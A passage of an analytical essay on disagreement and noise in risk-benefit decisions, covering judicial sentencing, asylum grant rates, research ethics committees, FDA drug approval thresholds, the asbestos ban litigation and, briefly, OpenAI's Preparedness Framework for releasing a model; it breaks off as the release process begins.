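Giving deciders the same files shows which cases they disagree about. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the reports that probation officers write before sentencing. Twenty of these were real, with the names and dates changed. In an extortion case, one judge chose three years in prison and another chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

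The weakness of this method is that the sentences are hypothetical. Judges may think less carefully when nobody will go to prison, and they never meet the defendant. Partridge and Eldridge doubted that a meeting would make the judges agree more, since a defendant who made a good impression would probably get a lower sentence from all of them. They were more worried about carelessness, so they looked only at judges with at least five years' experience, in eight cases involving familiar crimes, and found about as much disagreement.

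Neither method reveals who is right. A judge far from the average may be the only one deciding correctly.

### Asylum: the same courthouse, different odds

In an asylum case, an American immigration judge decides whether the applicant has suffered persecution, or fears it, on grounds that the law protects, such as religion or political opinion. This isn't a weighted balancing test, because the judge doesn't weigh a benefit against a harm. Asylum cases are still useful here because courts assign large numbers of them almost at random, which makes differences between judges unusually easy to measure.

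In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. They compared judges in the same court deciding asylum claims by people from the same country. The table shows one strict and one generous judge from each of the four largest courts.

| Court and applicants | Strict judge granted | Court average | Generous judge granted |
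|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Luck cannot explain gaps this large, even allowing for the choice of two extreme judges. The two Los Angeles judges heard 117 and 118 Chinese cases. If both had applied the same standard, their results would rarely have differed by more than about 13 percentage points, but they differed by 72.

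In Miami, half of the judges were outliers in Colombian cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted a judge as an outlier if the judge's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court's average, which in these cases meant below 15% or above 45%. The measure understates disagreement where most applicants succeed. New York judges granted 67% of Albanian claims on average, so a rate 50% higher would exceed 100%, and no judge could be an outlier on the high side.

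The same study found that an office can look consistent overall while its officers disagree widely about applicants from one country. Asylum officers decide many applications before they reach a judge. In one of the officers' eight regions, only one officer in eleven was an outlier across all the main countries that produce refugees. In Indian cases, however, 15 of the 39 officers were outliers, and their grant rates ran from 3% to 88%. The researchers suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how many Indian applicants were lying.

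Some of the variation was related to the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%, and the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for other factors. Applicants with lawyers won 45.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% for those without, but lawyers may choose the stronger cases.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later tried to separate the judge's influence from other factors. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimated that a representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum would vary by 47 percentage points across judges if the applicant had applied on their own initiative. The range was 57 points if they first asked for asylum when the government was already trying to deport them. GAO could not control for the merits of each claim because the courts' database did not record them. In 2008,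 GAO had found that in 14 of 19 courts the most generous judge was at least four times as likely as the strictest to grant asylum to people who had applied on their own initiative.

The spread has not narrowed since. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that publishes court data, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures combine applicants of different nationalities, and some judges served in stricter years than others, so they isolate differences between judges less well than the comparisons in *Refugee Roulette*.

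### Ethics committees and the allergy test

Research ethics committees apply a test much closer to balancing. In the United States, a university or hospital that wants to run an experiment on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board, often one it set up itself. The board must find that the risks to participants are "reasonable in relation to" the expected benefits. This standard does not require the benefits to exceed the risks by any particular margin, and the board's members decide what is reasonable.

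The rules for research on children are more specific. A committee may approve a study with no direct benefit to the child only if the risk is "minimal" or a "minor increase" over minimal. Minimal risk means the risk of harm or discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. The regulations don't define "minor increase" or "direct benefit".

For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 committee chairs and asked them to classify procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. The table gives some of their answers. The rows don't add up to 100% because some chairs did not know.

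| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Brain or body scan by MRI, no sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey about sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electrical test of the muscles | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

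The last two columns can determine whether a study happens. If a study using the allergy test offered no direct benefit to the children, 27% of the chairs would have had to reject it, while 66% thought it safe enough to approve. Two chairs picked at random from those who gave an answer would have a 41% chance of disagreeing. The highest possible chance for a yes-or-no question in a large group is 50%.

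The drug study shows most clearly that exact numbers need not produce agreement. The researchers told every chair the exact risk of death and that there were no other side effects, yet 37% would have allowed the study and 59% would not. The chairs must have disagreed about the standard, since they were all given the same risk. Shah and colleagues point out that a car trip across town in rush hour carries about the same risk of death for a child. By that comparison, the study was within the risks of daily life.

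The chairs also disagreed about what counts as a benefit. Sixty percent counted psychological counselling unrelated to the research, and 10% counted paying the child, although payment is not a benefit under official guidance. Committees that count different things as benefits could approve different studies even if they agreed about every risk.

The chairs answered short questions by telephone, without a full committee or a detailed research plan. A committee might correct a chair's odd opinion, and a detailed plan could settle some doubts about how a researcher would carry out the test. But in 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported that full committees at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites had also disagreed when they reviewed the same observational study. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. *Overcoming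 burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* attributes this kind of variation to the regulations, which by design leave each committee to determine the acceptable level of risk.

Members of a single committee may never notice how much committees differ. The National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* describes a committee that was unanimous in 97% of cases. Colleagues who spend time together and share precedents will often agree, but another committee might be just as unanimous in the opposite direction.

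An ethics committee resembles an AI lab's internal safety group in several ways. Most of its members usually work for the organisation whose project they review. That organisation gains money or prestige if the project goes ahead, while much of the risk falls on other people. Conflicts of interest can also go unrecorded. *IRB disclosure policies, review procedures found lacking* (O'Reilly, 2009) reported a survey of 107 committee chairs in which 27.4% of the committees did not require members to disclose financial conflicts, eight years after the medical colleges' association had recommended such disclosure.

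An ethics committee has more power and a little more independence than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. Federal rules require the committee to have at least one member from outside the institution, and the institution's officials may not approve a study that the committee has rejected. Because each AI lab reviews its own models, two groups do not normally judge the same case, and outsiders cannot compare their answers as Shah and colleagues compared those of the committee chairs.

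### The parts of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. Their *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* explains it with teams at a shooting range, where a team is biased if its shots land together but off target, and noisy if they scatter.

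*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer doctors, sets out its parts:

- **Level noise** is the difference in deciders' average severity. One judge is strict and another lenient.
- **Pattern noise** is the difference in how deciders react to particular cases. One judge is hard on fraud and easy on robbery, and a colleague is the reverse.
- **Occasion noise** is variation within one person, who may decide differently when tired or rushed. The book treats it as a part of pattern noise.

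The parts combine as squares: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Suppose three committee members score the risk of three studies from 0 to 10. They agree that each study has a benefit of 3. Their rule is to reject a study if its risk is more than twice its benefit, which here means a risk score above 6.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Member's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
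| Ben | 1 | 3 | 8 (reject) | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 7 (reject) | 9 (reject) | 7 |
| Study's average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The weighting factor is fixed at 2, but the members still agree only on Study 1.

Level noise is calculated from the members' averages in the last column, which differ from the overall average of 5 by −1, −1 and +2. The squares of these differences are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.

To find the pattern noise, we predict each score from the study's average and the member's usual severity. Ana usually scores 1 point below the average, so we expect 2, 4 and 6 from her. She gave 3, 5 and 4, which differ from the predictions by +1, +1 and −2. Ben's scores differ by −1, −1 and +2, and Carla's match the predictions exactly. The nine squared differences add up to 12 and average 1.33. System noise is therefore the square root of 2 + 1.33, or about 1.8 points.

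If Carla subtracted 3 from all her scores, the level noise would disappear, because every member would average 4. She would then approve all three studies. Ana and Ben would still disagree about Study 3, where their scores are 4 points apart. The table does not show occasion noise separately. To measure it, someone would have to show Ana the same study again months later, when she had forgotten her first score.

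Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, made a similar calculation for real judges. They asked 264 federal judges to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders, and based the calculation on 208 sets of answers. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison time. Disagreement between judges explained another 44%, with 21% due to differences in their average severity and 23% to their differing reactions to features such as the type of crime.

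Each imaginary case had only seven facts, so judges may have filled the gaps differently. But they also disagreed about what a sentence was for, and more facts would not necessarily resolve that. A majority chose the same main goal for the sentence, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender, in only three of the 16 cases.

Partridge and Eldridge found the same pattern in their 20 cases. Very few judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient, so asking the harshest judges to be more lenient would have removed little of the disagreement.

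### Sentencing guidelines before and after 2005

Congress tried to reduce these differences by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines. From November 1987, the guidelines gave federal judges a narrow range of sentences for each case and limited their freedom to depart from it. Before that, two typical judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in their average sentence. In 1988–93 the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The guidelines seem to have narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. The same figures imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35.

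In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, a law professor at Harvard, compared sentences from before and after the ruling. While the guidelines were mandatory, getting a relatively harsh judge instead of an average one added about 2.8 months to a sentence. Afterwards the difference roughly doubled. TRAC also found differences between judges in the same courthouse in some 370,000 cases from 2007 to 2011. Without a comparison from before *Booker*, this does not show that the differences changed.

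This is fairly good evidence that binding guidelines reduce level noise, because the gap narrowed when the guidelines took effect and widened when they became optional. It is weaker evidence that they reduce pattern noise, since two judges with the same average can still treat individual defendants very differently. Guidelines may also shift discretion to prosecutors, who have more influence over the result if the charge they choose largely determines the sentence.

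The ethics committees also had a guideline, but it did much less to make their judgments consistent. Sixty-two percent of the chairs told Shah and colleagues that they relied a great deal on the federal definition of minimal risk. Yet 70% rated the allergy test as more than minimal risk, although the definition covers routine medical tests and doctors use this one routinely. The sentencing guidelines gave judges a range in months, whereas the definition had chairs compare a procedure's risks with those of daily life, which they had to estimate themselves. A published list classifying common procedures would probably make their judgments more consistent, much as agreed good practice does for British safety inspectors.

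### Averaging, and scoring before discussion

Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the noise of the average is one person's noise divided by the square root of the number of people, so averaging four judgments halves the noise and averaging nine cuts it to a third. In the table, averaging gives the three studies scores of 3, 5 and 7, so the committee rejects only Study 3. Another committee drawn from similar people would be more likely to reach the same result than another single member would.

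The gain shrinks if people make the same errors. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, and let n be the number of members:

Noise of the average = noise of one person × √(r + (1 − r) / n).

If the correlation r between members' errors is 0.5, averaging four members' judgments cuts the noise by only about a fifth, and no number of members could cut it by more than 29%. Colleagues with the same training and employer probably have correlated errors, so adding a fifth person from the same team may reduce the noise very little.

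Discussion can raise the correlation further. If Carla speaks first and calls Study 3 a 9, Ana may be embarrassed to say 4. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate facts such as crime figures over several rounds. Students who could see one another's answers converged and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. This supports having members write down their scores before anyone speaks. However, the students were guessing numbers that someone could look up, and they had no expertise to share. An ethics committee may need to talk because, for example, only one member knows that the allergy test occasionally causes a severe reaction. The members could score separately, discuss their reasons and then score again, keeping both sets of scores.

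Decades ago, federal judges in the Eastern District of New York had to consult two colleagues in a sentencing council before passing sentence. Partridge and Eldridge found that ten judges from that district, working alone, still disagreed widely after years of taking part. Consultation may improve the decision in the case under discussion, but it had not taught these judges a common approach to apply alone. The experiment did not recreate the councils, so it could not measure how much a council changed the final sentence.

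### One committee for every site

A trial that runs at ten hospitals may need approval from ten committees. In 2002 *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* proposed a single committee for such trials, and quoted government inspectors who complained that local committees "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Since January 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies that run at multiple American sites to use a single committee.

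Central review removes disagreement between sites by design, but it also makes one committee's decision, right or wrong, apply to all of them. Suppose that each committee independently has a 71% chance of approving a study, the approval rate in the allergy-test figures among chairs who gave an answer. With ten local committees, about seven sites will open on average, but there is only a 3% chance that all ten will. With one central committee, the average is the same, but there is a 71% chance that all ten open and a 29% chance that none do.

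Ten local reviews of a dangerous study give ten chances for someone to spot the problem, and a refusal at one hospital can alert the others. They mostly cause delay when the study is safe and useful. Under central review, similar studies may still get different decisions because they may go to different central committees.

### When everyone is wrong together

All of these remedies can produce agreement on the wrong answer. Kahneman and colleagues divide error into bias and noise, and the two combine as squares:

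Average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a group of reviewers' scores have 2 points of noise and no bias, so their average squared error is 4. A new guideline makes all the reviewers give the same score, but that score is 3 points too low. The noise falls to zero and the average squared error rises to 9. Someone who measured only disagreement would conclude that the guideline had fully succeeded, even though it made the scores less accurate.

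American asylum decisions are becoming more uniform in this way. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94% of cases in June 2026. Over two fiscal years, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of the number employed at the start. Some of the change came from judges who stayed. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout 2021–26, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

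When judges grant half of all claims, two judges picked at random could disagree in up to 50% of cases. At June's grant rate of 5.5%, they could disagree in at most about 10%. An applicant's odds now depend less on which judge hears the case, but an applicant with a strong claim is not necessarily safer. TRAC cautions that government policy and the mix of cases also affect denial rates, so the figures can't be used to tell how many of the new refusals are mistakes.

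The dispute over sentencing guidelines raises the same problem. After *Booker*, the Sentencing Commission published reports suggesting that wider judicial discretion had increased racial disparity. Federal Defenders' *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report Suggesting that Increased Judicial Discretion Leads to Greater* (2018), a fact sheet from lawyers who represent defendants, called the analysis flawed and argued that mandatory sentencing would make racial injustice worse. The defenders have an interest in the argument, but federal penalties for crack cocaine are a clear example of how a rule could spread an injustice evenly. Until 2010, the law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of crack offences were Black. Judges who all applied that ratio were consistent with one another. Congress then cut the ratio to 18 to 1.

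Some scholars would therefore accept a good deal of noise. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky responds to *Refugee Roulette* by warning against drastic remedies. *Refugee Roulette* recommended better training and more independent appeals, not drastic remedies. It rejected quotas for grant rates, which would push judges towards the average even if the average was wrong.

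Detecting a shared error requires comparing the decisions with a fact that does not depend on the deciders. Shah and colleagues could do this for the drug study because they had figures on children's deaths in cars. This is much harder in asylum cases, where judges seldom learn what happened to people whose claims failed.

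## Drugs and asbestos: proving the balance before or after sale

When decision-makers disagree about a risk, or have little evidence of it, the default outcome often stands. American law has set opposite defaults for medicines and industrial chemicals. A new drug stays off the market until the company developing it (the sponsor) shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a chemical already in use could stay on sale unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proved that it posed an "unreasonable risk".

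Neither test specifies how much one side of the balance must outweigh the other. Suppose a product has a benefit of 10, its harm is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and nobody can find out which. If it is a drug, patients go without it because the sponsor has failed to prove its case, whereas if it is an industrial chemical, factories keep using it because EPA has failed to prove its own.

The default also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A drug sponsor earns nothing until it has paid for trials. A chemical company had less reason to look for harm, because its product could stay on sale without that evidence. Rothschild (2024) writes that nobody has ever tested the vast majority of these chemicals for safety. Putting the burden on the seller can also do harm, since patients may die while they wait for a drug that works. Anyone who proposes that governments approve AI models before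 release has to accept a similar delay.

### The template for a drug decision

A sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and must also show that the drug is safe. Because every drug can have side effects, FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guide for companies, treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. In 2012 Congress told the agency to use a structured framework for this comparison, which changed how FDA explains its decisions. Congress specified that the framework would not alter the criteria for approval, so the amount of benefit a drug needs stayed the same.

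The framework is a table with four rows. Reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. This is how they might fill it in for a hypothetical drug that treats a fatal lung disease.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Half of patients die within three years | Patients may reasonably accept serious risks |
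| Current treatments | One drug, which fails in 40% of patients | Those patients have no good option |
| Benefit | 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in a one-year trial; the effect may not last | The benefit is large and concerns survival |
| Risk and risk management | 8 cases of liver failure per 1,000, mostly in people with earlier liver disease | A warning, blood tests and excluding those people should lower the risk |

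The reviewers then write a short summary of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and why.

FDA prefers this kind of reasoned judgement to a single score because the weight of a risk depends on the other rows. Eight cases of liver failure per 1,000 may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease, but would probably rule out a drug for mild headaches. According to the guide, the agency tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist or when the people taking a drug are healthy. A scoring formula would have to weigh benefit against harm differently for nearly every drug. Its total could also hide that nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a year.

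FDA can also approve a lower dose, limit the drug to patients for whom other treatments have failed, or require further studies after the drug goes on sale. Each of these options has its own benefits and risks, much as each possible injunction would harm the two sides differently. FDA judges the patients as a group, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would choose to take.

FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* lists clarity, transparency and consistency among the agency's aims. The template probably helps least with consistency. Two teams could write the same evidence in the left-hand column and reach opposite conclusions in the right-hand one, because nothing sets the weights. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to give several teams the same application, as Shah and colleagues did with their list of procedures.

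The template lets an outsider see which row a disagreement comes from. FDA posts its reviews of approved drugs online after removing trade secrets. For decades it kept most of its refusal letters confidential, which made it hard to compare rejected drugs with approved ones. It began publishing the letters in 2025.

### A threshold that depends on the disease

A drug has to do well enough in a trial to show that it works before anyone weighs its benefits against its side effects. By convention, it passes if an ineffective drug would do that well no more than 2.5% of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this threshold should be if it depended on how severe the disease is.

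Their reasoning resembles Kaplan's. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method.

1. **Score the disease.** Severity runs from 0 to 1. It is the year's deaths plus the years people lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease.
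2. **Score the side effects.** The same formula, applied to American data on harm from medical treatment, gives 0.07. The method uses this figure for every drug.
3. **Set the starting odds.** Before the trial, the drug has an even chance of working.
4. **Minimise the expected harm.** A computer finds the trial size and threshold that do least harm overall. It counts people who take a useless drug during the trial, and patients elsewhere who wait longer for a good one.

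The table compares two cancers. The severity scores come from the working paper and the thresholds from the 2019 article. The last row applies Kaplan's formula to the scores.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Rejecting an effective drug, compared with approving an ineffective one | 10 times as bad | 0.7 times as bad |
| Best threshold | 23.9% to 27.8% | 1.2% to 1.5% |
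| Ineffective drugs that would pass, per 1,000 tested | 239 to 278 | 12 to 15 |
| Chance of working needed for approval | 9% | 58% |

The usual threshold lets through 25 of every 1,000 ineffective drugs. On these figures, it is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The ten-to-one ratio for pancreatic cancer is the same as Blackstone's, but it favours approving the drug.

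Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards to find what kind of disease would justify the usual 2.5% threshold. Depending on the trial's other settings, the disease would have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and at most about 25,000 patients. None of the 25 leading causes of death they studied fits that description. An outsider can use this method to work out what values a threshold implies, even if the people who chose it never stated any.

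The results depend heavily on the inputs. Prostate cancer scores low because many men live with it for years, but a man whose cancer has spread is much worse off. A drug for pancreatic cancer may be much more toxic than average. If its side effects scored 0.7, it would need about a 50% chance of working to deserve approval, instead of 9%.

The result also depends on the assumption that a candidate drug is as likely to work as not. At a threshold of 27.8%, with trials that detect nearly every effective drug, about 78% of approved drugs would work if half of all candidates did. If only one candidate in ten worked, the figure would fall to about 28%, and most patients would be taking an ineffective drug. The method would give a stricter threshold for those lower odds, but someone has to estimate the odds first.

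These weaknesses are easy to find because every input is written down. A critic who thinks 0.07 is too low can replace it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a written conclusion in FDA's template. The template already takes severity into account, but separately from the statistical threshold. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the published descriptions of FDA's faster programmes for serious diseases mention no change to that threshold.

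### The 1989 asbestos ban

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers used in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. EPA started work on a rule in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the agency banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future.

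Companies that made or used asbestos challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court struck it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The ban as a whole cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the court looked at EPA's estimates for each product, which varied far more.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life |
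|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for more than 100 of the lives saved, at a much lower cost per life. By EPA's low estimates, the last four products in the table accounted for about $200 million of the $450 million total cost but only about seven of the lives saved. The average cost per life across all products hid this very poor trade-off.

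### Why the court rejected the ban

The main problem was that EPA had not compared the ban with any milder measure. TSCA required the agency to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements", and listed the available measures, from a total ban down through limits on particular uses to warning labels and record-keeping. The court held that EPA had to start with the least burdensome measure, work out the costs and benefits of each one, and show that nothing milder than the measure it chose would reduce the risk enough. EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new rules and one with no asbestos. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

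This made the ban look better than it was. The industry argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by up to 90%. If deaths fell in proportion, controls would save about 92 of the 102 lives EPA expected the brake ban to save, and the ban would save only 10 more. The court was willing to leave such estimates to EPA, but EPA had refused to make one.

The agency also introduced important evidence too late. For some products it had no direct measurements of how much asbestos workers inhaled, so it borrowed figures from similar jobs. It announced these "analogous exposure" estimates only after the hearings had ended, yet they accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefit of the gasket ban. For the estimates, EPA assumed that more than 50,000 workers handled gaskets, though a few years earlier it had counted 768 people installing and removing them. EPA also refused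 to let the companies cross-examine some of its witnesses. The court called that a mistake, but would not have overturned the rule on that ground alone.

EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, and treated any later ones as "unquantified benefits" that helped to justify the ban's cost. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the count left out many of the deaths the ban was meant to prevent. This mistake made EPA's own case look weaker, but the court still held it against the agency. The judges reasoned that unmeasured benefits may tip a close case but cannot justify unlimited costs.

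For the lives it did count, EPA discounted from the date a worker breathed in the dust, and the judges also objected to this because they wanted it to use the date of the illness. At 3% a year, 100 deaths prevented thirty years from now count as about 41. Unlike HSE, the court insisted on discounting costs and benefits alike. It also found that EPA had counted the number of people exposed to brake dust twice, once in its estimate of harm and again as a separate reason for the ban.

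EPA had also declined to assess how dangerous the substitutes for asbestos were, although it accepted that some could cause cancer. The court wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. Plastic pipe, the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe, is made with vinyl chloride, and EPA had estimated elsewhere that plants making the plastic could cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. But that estimate doesn't show how many extra deaths the switch from asbestos pipe would cause, which is the figure that matters, and the court didn't have that figure either.

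The evidence on brakes was stronger. An EPA-commissioned study warned that asbestos-free replacements might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. If so, a ban could cause more deaths on the road than it prevented in workshops. Most new cars already had asbestos-free brakes, and the court thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars looked reasonable.

EPA did not have to investigate every possible substitute, but once someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare that substitute with asbestos. The draft rule on deepfakes divides the burden similarly.

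Some products had no substitute. EPA replied that a company could apply for a waiver if nobody invented a substitute in time. The court pointed out that the statute required EPA to justify banning a product, whereas the waiver would make the company justify keeping it.

Finally, the court thought some of the costs were absurd. It left the agency to decide what a life is worth, but concluded that an agency willing to spend $23.7 million to save a third of a life had not really weighed the costs. If a life is valued at $5 million, the gasket ban would fail a one-for-one comparison but pass if the law tolerated costs of up to twice the benefit. The pipe ban would fail even if the law tolerated costs of eight times the benefit. The court could therefore reject the pipe ban without choosing a weighting factor, though it would have needed one to decide about gaskets.

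### What close review needs, and what it costs

TSCA required courts to set aside a rule unless "substantial evidence" in the record supported it. That is a much stricter check than the abuse-of-discretion review applied to trial judges' rulings on evidence. It is still deferential, because the agency wins even if reasonable people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The court refused to second-guess EPA's decision to treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. It also let the agency ban future uses and products that companies had stopped making, but it was strict about comparisons that EPA had never made.

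A court needs a record that closes before the decision to review it in this way, so that critics can answer the evidence. TSCA specified the record's contents, including public comments, hearing transcripts, and EPA's own statement of the health effects, substitutes and economic consequences. The judges could criticise the cost per life saved only because EPA had published the costs and the number of lives saved for each product.

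The court also needs the agency's reasons to stay fixed, because nobody can test an answer if the agency may adjust one number whenever a critic refutes another. When the pipe industry showed that one of EPA's exposure figures was too high, EPA agreed but replied that another figure was probably too low, so the total was about right. The court rejected this argument and wrote, "A conclusion is no better than the methodology used to reach it."

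The record also has to include the alternatives, because a reviewer who sees only the chosen option can judge only whether it is better than doing nothing, and many bad decisions meet that standard.

All of this is expensive, and EPA still lost after spending ten years on the rule. Rothschild writes that the agency never again tried to use its TSCA authority in this way, and that people long considered the law a dead letter. The court's decision may not be the only reason. The court had sent the rule back for more work and all but invited a narrower ban on asbestos brakes in new cars, so EPA could have made the missing comparisons and tried again. It didn't, perhaps because it lacked the money, the will or any hope of winning, and most of the products it had tried to ban remained legal.

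How much harm an agency does by giving up depends on whether products can be sold without its approval. When EPA stopped acting, hazardous products stayed on sale. If courts examined drug approvals this closely and FDA became equally cautious, effective drugs would stay off the market. Close review makes it harder to act for whoever has to justify the action, so it strengthens whichever default the law sets.

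### Removing cost from the question

In 2016 Congress rewrote TSCA. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If it is, EPA must restrict the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, and it considers costs only when choosing among restrictions. Congress also deleted the requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" restriction. For new chemicals, the law moved closer to the drug model, because EPA must now make a finding on the risk before a company can start production.

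If a solvent had a harm of 10 and a benefit of 50, EPA would have struggled to call its risk unreasonable under the old law. Under the new one, EPA can't consider the benefit when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable. This makes it easier for EPA to start regulating, but "unreasonable" now needs a level of acceptable risk to define it, as does OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

EPA used the new law in March 2024 to ban several remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported. Chemical companies' trade associations challenged the ban in court, arguing that it went too far. Public health groups complained that it left out other types and uses of asbestos, and a steelworkers' union wanted more protection for workers during the transition.

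On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The court held that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, the right to sue that comes from suffering a real injury. The judges raised this problem a few days before the hearing, after EPA had initially not done so.

The ban therefore remains in force. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But its survival doesn't show whether EPA's reasons were good, because the court never examined them once it found that no challenger had standing.

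Another case from the same court suggests that the 2016 changes have not made EPA's rules safe from being overturned. In 2024 the agency also restricted the solvent methylene chloride, banning 40 of its 53 uses and allowing the other 13 under strict controls. The Fifth Circuit threw out that rule on its merits in September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that the judges also threw out EPA's underlying finding that the solvent's risk was unreasonable. Jones (2026) writes in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the court rejected both the legal reasoning and the evidence behind the rule. The court sent the matter back to EPA, and companies do not have to follow the 2024 bans or exposure limits until the agency produces a new rule.

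## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, no regulator had the role for AI models that the FDA has for drugs. OpenAI applied its own rule, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the framework's highest level of danger.

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of danger. Both need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical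 model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

The framework gives no figure for "sufficiently", so it permits reviewers to read the word differently. Suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack costing $300 billion, and that safeguards cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected damage falls from $6 billion a year to $600 million. One reviewer might approve the model because the risk is ten times smaller. Another might refuse because 0.2% is still too high for a catastrophe. A third might compare the $600 million with the model's value to its users.

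Reviewers should try to recommend safeguards that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so disruption has some influence on their recommendations. But OpenAI does not specify how much disruption a given reduction in risk would justify.

### From capability tests to a decision

A release goes through four steps.

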